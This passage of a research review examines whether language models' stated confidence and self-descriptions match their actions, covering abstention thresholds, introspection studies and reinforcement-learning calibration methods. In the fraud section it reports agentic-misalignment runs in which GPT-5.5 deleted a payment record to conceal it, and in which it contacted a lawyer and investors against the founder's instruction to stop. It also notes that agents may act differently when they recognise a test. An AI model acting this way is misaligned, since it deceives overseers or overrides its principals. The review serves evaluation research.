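An auditor who checked only whether the models follow the rule would approve model A, even though 21 of its 50 actions are wrong. Checking only accuracy would lead the auditor to approve model B without learning that its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it will act. Model B acts only half the time after stating 90% or more, and nothing in its record suggests that it would act more often if its operator lowered the threshold to 70%.

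The figure of 60 also mixes two kinds of mismatch, acting below the stated threshold and holding back above it. Read literally, "I act only when I am at least 90% sure" forbids only the first, so model B never broke its rule and model A broke it five times. Reporting the two separately is better because acting below the threshold matters most when actions are dangerous, while holding back above it matters most when inaction is dangerous.

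If model B's confidence were accurate, its actions would be right more than 90% of the time overall, since some of its ratings would be 95% or 99%. Its observed rate of exactly 90% suggests that its actions near the threshold are right less than 90% of the time. But the sample is small, and 36 right out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%.

The counts do not show whether either model describes its rule correctly. Model B might have a steady rule of acting whenever it states 97% or more, but report the wrong number for it. Or it might decide on some other basis, such as how easily it could undo the action. To find out, an auditor would need the individual ratings and some information about each situation.

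### How a threshold can look obeyed and protect little

We would expect Model A's record if stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit. The stated confidence and the action would then agree because both reflect that readiness, whether or not the model is right.

One way to measure how much protection the threshold gives is to compare how often the model holds back when it would have been wrong with how often it does when it would have been right. Suppose model A would have been right in 55 of the 100 situations if it had always acted. Then it held back in 24 of the 45 situations where it would have been wrong (53%) and in 26 of the 55 where it would have been right (47%). Holding back in these 50 situations raised its accuracy when it did act from 55% to 58%.

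Real models show differences of a similar size. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, the models that didn't reason withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on both tests, by 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points. Withholding answers helped somewhat, though very little at the low end of that range.

Applying the threshold perfectly would not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues recalculated their RiskEval scores as if every model had applied the rational threshold to its own stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 and above, all ten models improved but still scored below zero, which is what a model gets by always abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from −0.775 to −0.462, and GPT-5-nano had the highest score, at −0.004.

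### Accurate answers from models that ignore the threshold

Something close to case B also occurs in practice. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a confidence threshold and a matching scoring rule. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

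The models answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold, and 81% to 84% of those answers were right. That accuracy meets a threshold of 50% or 75%, but not 90%. An auditor who tested only at 75% would have seen a few fairly accurate answers and might have attributed them to the threshold, when the models were reluctant to answer at any threshold.

Moon also looked for questions that a model declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one. A model that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs can never do this. Without the added line, it happened on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model. Stated confidence only weakly predicted whether models answered. They did so about 6 percentage points more often when their rating was above the threshold than when it was below. This difference is uncertain because most ratings were near the top of the scale and a different grading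 method gave a slightly negative result.

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it doesn't know how sure it is. To test this, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models applied the rule better (Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31), but this ability was evidently not enough, because the threshold still barely affected how often they abstained on their own answers.

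Stronger models seem to follow thresholds more closely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* compares instructed and effective thresholds for decisions about kidney disease screening, players' hidden roles in the game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. The prompts expressed each threshold in three equivalent ways, as a probability, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed levels, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B deviated more and were more sensitive to the wording. This is good evidence that thresholds can work as instructions, but the highest one tested was 33%. The study measured effective thresholds on a scale tied to the probabilities the models stated, so it shows how well they followed the rule, not how often they were right.

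### Can models describe how they decide?

The experimenters set all these thresholds. For a model to report its own threshold accurately, it also needs access to the rule it follows. Most research on whether models have this access concerns the weights they give to different considerations.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional shoppers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each shopper had five random weights, between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and picked the option with the higher weighted total. The weights never appeared in the training examples. The researchers then used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it was applying, and had the model report those weights in separate runs.

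The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what shoppers want does not explain the result. Training on correct reports for half of the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The self-descriptions are real but imprecise, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the weights used.

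A model can learn to make good decisions well before it can describe accurately how it makes them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and tested them at different points in training. Early on, the weights behind the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it used at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An auditor who asks a newly trained agent about its rule may therefore get a poor answer even if the agent applies the rule well.

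Atkinson and colleagues also measured which trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. This suggests that accurate reports rely on some of the same mechanisms as the choices. Auditors with access to a model's internals can therefore compare the two patterns to check its self-description.

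Even an accurate report doesn't show that a model observes its decision as it makes it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that the models in *Self-Interpretability* may have stored facts about their preferences during training and later recalled them. They also re-examined the method of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that models can monitor a small subset of their internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the same labels at least as well as the models did, so the task did not require access to internal states. A recalled description is still useful to an auditor while it is accurate, but it could become outdated if further training changed the decisions but not the description.

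Models also describe their preferences imperfectly when nobody has trained those preferences in. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four families of models choose between drugs, policies or software described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple weighted rule fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The models named the attribute with the most influence in that rule 61% of the time.

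That 61% is hard to interpret. The fitted rule predicts the wrong choice about a fifth of the time, and in those cases it picks an attribute that favours the rejected option, which a model would have little reason to name. If models only ever named attributes that favoured their choice, the match was about 76% where the rule predicted correctly. But usually only one or two attributes favour the chosen option, so naming one of them at random would match roughly 60% of the time (assuming the attribute levels were drawn evenly). The models' explanations matched more often than that, but not by a wide margin.

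### A threshold for calling an apple red

*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a threshold that a model reports about itself. The researchers asked five models that can read images what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. They also showed the models line drawings of objects with a known share of the pixels coloured, and asked what colour each object was. A model followed its stated rule if it named the colour when the share was at or above its threshold and said white when the share was below it.

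GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a typical colour, even though it could accurately estimate how much of an object was coloured when asked. In one example, it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and still called it red. All five models followed their rules better for abstract shapes, which have no typical colour. Their stated thresholds also changed with the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold rose from about 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones.

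Some of these failures may have occurred because the models misread the question as asking for the object's typical colour. When a drawing had no colour, four of the models, including GPT-5-mini, still named the typical colour 15% to 25% of the time.

The researchers also tested 173 people, who on average stated a threshold of 60% if asked before seeing the pictures and 52% if asked afterwards, but actually switched to naming the colour at about 33% and 26% respectively. The researchers attribute this gap to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, and conclude that people do follow their rules. But the overestimates they cite, 10% to 20%, are too small to explain stated thresholds about twice the effective ones. The clearer difference between people and models is that people applied much the same rule to every kind of picture but misstated its threshold, while the models' rule depended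 on the object.

The share of coloured pixels is easier to check than a model's confidence, because the experimenters know the true share. A model that describes a confidence threshold can be wrong about the threshold, its own confidence, or both.

### Describing an attitude to risk

A model might describe its attitude to risk more accurately than it reports an exact threshold. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked.

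However, self-description and behaviour can change independently. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026) steered four open models while they played two gambling games or answered questionnaires. Steering directions built from descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but clearly changed behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers.

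Supporting the separate-states picture would take a pair of interventions like this one, but on confidence instead of risk-taking. The directions built from choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they may represent something as narrow as turning over more cards.

Without steering, some models' self-reports match their behavior much better than others'. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.25 between what models said about specific tasks and what they did, with 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a worse match for general self-descriptions, with a correlation of −0.14 between models' ratings of their own guardedness and how guarded people judged them to be. A model's statement that it is cautious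 is therefore weak evidence about its threshold.

### An agent that reports suspected fraud

Suppose a company tells an accounting agent to report suspected fraud only if it is at least 90% certain, and the agent says it follows this rule. If it behaved like model A, it would make 21 false accusations in 50 reports while its log showed 90% compliance. If it behaved like model B, it would make 4 false accusations but fail to report 40 cases in which it had stated at least 90% certainty.

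How often such an agent is right also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a hypothetical agent reports 80% of frauds and 5% of innocent cases. If half of the test cases are frauds, 94% of its reports are right. If 1% of the company's real cases are frauds, only 14% of its reports are right. Unless the agent allows for how rare fraud is, a certainty that was accurate in testing will be far too high in use.

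Outcomes need to be checked even when a model explains its decisions convincingly. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that investigated 60 cases with the help of a classifier's fraud score. The agent was right in 39 cases, while applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the score alone was right in 43. The difference is small, but the agent often wrote a coherent rationale even when it changed a correct decision to a wrong one.

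A non-exhaustive search found no studies of agents reporting wrongdoing that record both stated certainty and action. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scenario, in which an agent works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing a company. The founder has paid himself $35,000 and wants to send investors notices with a figure that hides the payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices and deleted the record of the payment. In another, it refused to send them. In a third, it sent them, found stronger evidence, and then warned a lawyer and the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

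The researchers report what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning, but they do not report any stated certainty of fraud. It is therefore unclear whether the stronger evidence in the third run pushed GPT-5.5 past some threshold or the runs differed for other reasons.

Whether an agent reports also depends on more than its certainty. Lynch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules tell its models to refuse to help with illicit acts but not to act as law enforcers. A model that follows those rules might be 99% sure of a fraud and still not report it. Unless a test explicitly authorises the agent to report, researchers could mistake its failure to report for low certainty.

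### What a test would have to measure

Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. A test of the fraud-reporting agent would need more than this. It would use cases whose truth the experimenters know, including innocent ones that look suspicious, and record:

- the certainty the agent states before it decides, with some runs in which nobody asks for a number, to show whether stating one changes the decision
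- what the agent does, with reporting, asking a person, refusing to continue and doing nothing as separate outcomes
- the agent's description of its own rule, collected in a separate run
- its decisions on the same cases under several instructed thresholds, with repeated runs of each
- for open models, a probe's reading of the hidden state just before the decision

With these records, researchers could count how often the agent reported a case below the threshold or failed to report one above it, and compare its effective threshold with the one it describes. They could also calculate what share of its reports were correct and what share of actual frauds it reported, adjusting for the rate of fraud the company expects. The probe would help show whether an agent that reports too readily has evidence of its own mistakes that its stated certainty doesn't reflect.

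The test would also need many reports. Even if every report were correct, it would take 29 of them to rule out a true accuracy of 90% or less at the usual 95% confidence level. Real frauds are too rare to supply these quickly, so most of the evidence would have to come from constructed cases. An agent that recognises a case as constructed may behave differently than it would if it believed the case was real.

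## Can a model's actions be made to follow its confidence?

An operator can make a model's actions follow its stated confidence by applying a threshold to the number it states, instead of letting the model decide. Researchers have also trained models to abstain more when a prompt demands more certainty. Both methods depend on how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and making its actions follow its confidence does not by itself improve that.

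### Applying the threshold from outside

The simplest remedy leaves the model unchanged. A program reads the stated confidence $c$, keeps the answer if $c \ge \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and otherwise replaces it with an abstention. Wang and colleagues used this rule to recalculate their RiskEval scores. The table compares the scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without the rule for seven of the ten models, again averaged over penalties of 10 and above.

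| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, external rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

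At any one penalty, the score is

$$\text{share answered} \times \left(\text{accuracy of those answers} - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

so it can approach 0 because the surviving answers are accurate enough or because few answers survive. For GPT-5-nano, the second explanation is more likely. The rule disagreed with about four in five of its decisions, presumably nearly all of them decisions to answer, so most of the gain came from answering much less.

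Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less because its stated confidence was inflated. The rule matched 62% of its decisions, most of which were answers. By the formula above, fewer than a quarter of the answers the rule allowed were right. A 91% threshold can't block a wrong answer that the model rates at 95%. GPT-4.1-mini was also badly overconfident, but it often stated 90%, just below the threshold, so the rule blocked more of its wrong answers.

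The rule works better when a model's stated confidence is closer to its actual accuracy. On GPQA, averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.156 to 0.264 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386. Gemma 3n, which had a calibration error of 0.54 on GPQA, was the only model that still scored below zero.

### Fitting the rule to the model

An operator can also use labelled examples to learn how well a particular model's ratings predict its accuracy. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate their chances of solving a problem before attempting it, then rate their answer afterwards. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for more or less time when their ratings were low.

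The researchers then used a classifier, instead of the model, to decide from the two ratings whether to accept an answer or have the model try again. They fitted a separate classifier for each model on 100 labelled problems. If there were several attempts, a final step picked one. This method raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 science, programming and visual reasoning problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them without ratings reached 53.7%, at nearly twice the cost.

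The ratings may not explain all of the improvement, because each new attempt also received the earlier answers and the model's reasons for doubting them. The researchers left the ratings out of the final step because ratings of different attempts at the same problem often barely differed and did not reliably identify the best one. The ratings were more useful for finding problems that needed more work than for choosing between answers.

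### A threshold on a probe's reading

Probes usually rank answers better than stated confidence does, so an operator might apply the threshold to a probe's reading instead. This requires access to the model's hidden states, which the developer of a closed model has but its customers don't. It also requires labelled answers to train the probe and check its calibration. A given reading also has to correspond to the same chance of being correct when the task changes.

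In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a method that also trains a critic, a second network that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. Like a linear probe, the critic learns from marked answers and gives an estimate that the model doesn't have to write. The critic was much better calibrated on very hard mathematics problems, where its calibration error was 0.06 and its AUROC 0.88, than on SimpleQA, where its calibration error was 0.67 and its AUROC 0.73.

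The model got only 3% of the SimpleQA questions right, so the critic typically overestimated its chances by more than 60 percentage points. A 90% threshold that worked on mathematics would have let through many wrong answers about facts. The ranking degraded less than the calibration, so rescaling the estimates on labelled questions from the new task could correct some of the error. An agent that moves between many kinds of task would need labelled questions for each kind.

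*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models together with a linear probe that reads out their confidence. The probe's readings correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on test questions, while the confidence stated by models without this training correlated at 0.04. But the trained confidence tracked different things depending on how similar the test questions were to the training questions, which is another reason to recheck a probe on unfamiliar tasks.

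### Training the stated number

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can make the stated number itself more accurate. Wu and colleagues derived a reward for this by averaging the result of an external threshold rule over every possible threshold. If a model states confidence $p$ and $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$R = 2pv - p^2$$

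If the model states confidence $p$ and its true chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$. This is highest when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. The $q^2$ term also rewards the model for being right more often.

After Qwen3-4B was trained on mathematics, the calibration error of its stated confidence on the very hard problems fell from 0.63 to 0.18, and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.90. On SimpleQA, the error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. The researchers tested abstention only by applying an external threshold to the stated confidence, so the model did not decide whether to abstain.

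Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained stated confidence mainly to match a different target, the consistency of the model's own answers. If a model gives the same answer every time, it should state high confidence even if the answer is wrong. For the metacognitive feedback, the model also estimates what share of its confidence ratings match its consistency. Among responses whose ratings match better than average, training gives more weight to those with accurate estimates.

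The method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 means a perfect match. Reinforcement learning without the second prediction reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method may make abstention more reliable, but they tested only what the models reported.

Other studies also examined models' reports but not their decisions. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to rate their answers and to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) rewarded a model both for correct answers and for truthfully saying whether it knew the answer. Cacioli did not test decisions either, but training the model's numerical confidence reports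 lowered its accuracy, so the training evidently changed more than those reports.

### Agreement without accuracy

Correcting a model's stated confidence may not change how it acts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 95% confidence every time. If training lowers the stated confidence to 60%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but it may still answer all 100 questions. An external rule that blocks answers below 90% confidence would then block all of them, including the 60 right ones. When Miao and Ungar used steering to correct a model's stated confidence, its answers also stayed the same.

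Training can also bring confidence and behaviour into agreement by changing only how a model describes its behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to describe their own behaviour more accurately. A model that answers every question whatever the penalty could learn to report that it does so. The honest report would help an auditor, but the model would make as many mistakes as before. The paper cautions that its improvements are not direct evidence that the models gained privileged access to the causes of their outputs.

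Liu and colleagues show that a better match with the model's own consistency can come with a worse match to the truth. They compared that consistency with correctness using the Brier score, where lower is better. Llama scored 0.26 with metacognitive feedback and 0.20 with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the more faithful version was reporting a less accurate signal. This trade-off isn't inevitable, because metacognitive feedback gave the better score for Qwen3-8B (0.19 against 0.26), and both models improved on their untrained versions.

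### Training only the decision

If stated confidence and action draw on the same internal information, training one might improve the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in a version of the delegate game. The training examples showed only whether to answer or delegate, with no confidence numbers. After training, the model's stated confidence more closely matched its uncertainty between the answer options, even though the researchers measured that uncertainty in a separate run.

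This is hard to explain if reports and decisions depend on entirely separate states. After training, the hidden states behind the confidence reports also held more information about answer uncertainty. Intervening on the relevant directions in those states changed the reports while largely preserving accuracy.

However, the study compared stated confidence with the model's own uncertainty, not with whether its answers were right. A model that is wrongly sure of an answer could score well by stating high confidence. The transfer is therefore good evidence that the model's stated confidence and its actions are linked, but not that either became a better indicator of whether its answers were right.

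### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test prompts state a confidence target and the matching penalty for wrong answers. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the target and otherwise says "I don't know". They proposed this for evaluation, but other researchers have since used the same scoring to train models.

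Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate copy of a model for each penalty for wrong answers. On competition-style mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time when trained with no penalty and 2.8% when trained with a penalty of 10. Its abstention rate rose from almost zero to 34%.

This caution also reduced the share of right answers, from 88.5% to 62.9%. If the model would otherwise have given the same answers, about three quarters of those it newly withheld were right. Withholding them still made sense, because with a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of at least 91%. On medical questions, a smaller model trained with the same penalty abstained more than 99% of the time. None of the medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions they chose to answer, so the penalty justified abstaining on nearly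 all of them.

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared training a model's action with training its stated confidence. They trained the comparison model with RLCR, which rewards correct answers and calibrated stated confidence, and applied the matching threshold to that confidence from outside the model. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the mathematics problems.

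| Penalty | Required confidence | Trained number with external rule | Trained action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 / 7.4 / 5.3 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.2 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 / 5.8 / 13.3 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7 / 2.6 / 54.7 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 |

Training the action gave better scores at all four penalties, and the advantage was largest at 10. Some of that advantage may come from the other model stating its confidence too coarsely. Its results at thresholds of 67% and 83% are almost identical, so it rarely stated a confidence between them. If it rated many good answers at 90%, a threshold of 91% would have rejected them all, and a slightly lower threshold might have done much better.

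Training a separate copy of the model for each penalty is impractical when users have different requirements. The researchers also trained a single model with varying penalties in the prompt, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 across the separate copies. Wu and colleagues had tried something similar with confidence thresholds, but their model's refusals did not change with the threshold.

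### Why one model failed to learn many thresholds

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm that Wu and colleagues used, called GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

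$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. Suppose half of the responses are right and half are wrong. At a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and so are the advantages. At a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are still 1 and −1 despite the larger penalty for wrong answers.

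The same thing happens whenever a group contains only two of the three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain), and few groups contained all three. Removing the division preserves the penalty, but then the largest penalties dominate training and make it unstable. The new method, RLEC, therefore shrinks the rewards for high targets, slightly at first and more strongly as training continues. It scales all three rewards by the same factor, so the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining does not change.

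This fits the partial success of the single model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained. Their version of the algorithm already left out the division, and their model responded to the penalty, though weakly.

A single 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC followed the targets much more closely. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Models trained with earlier methods barely changed as the target rose.

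Training the action directly did not clearly help the model choose which questions to answer. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR plus an external threshold in a 30-billion-parameter model, and the two had similar error rates when they answered the same share of questions. RLEC's main advantage was finer control. It responded to targets in steps of one percentage point and could become more cautious than RLCR, which stated its confidence only in steps of ten points. In the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC met the targets more closely, but RLCR had the better overall score.

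The SimpleQA results show most clearly that a model can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. The larger RLEC model's accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only to answer correctly. The RLEC model still lost fewer points in scoring because it had learned to answer fewer hard factual questions, but it had not learned to recognise the few it could get right.

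RLEC's decisions follow the target in the prompt, but the model never states a confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether its stated confidence would match its actions. Researchers could ask the trained model for its confidence in a separate run and check whether it answers when that number is above the target. They could also run the Llama experiment in reverse, training only the stated confidence and then letting the model decide whether to answer.
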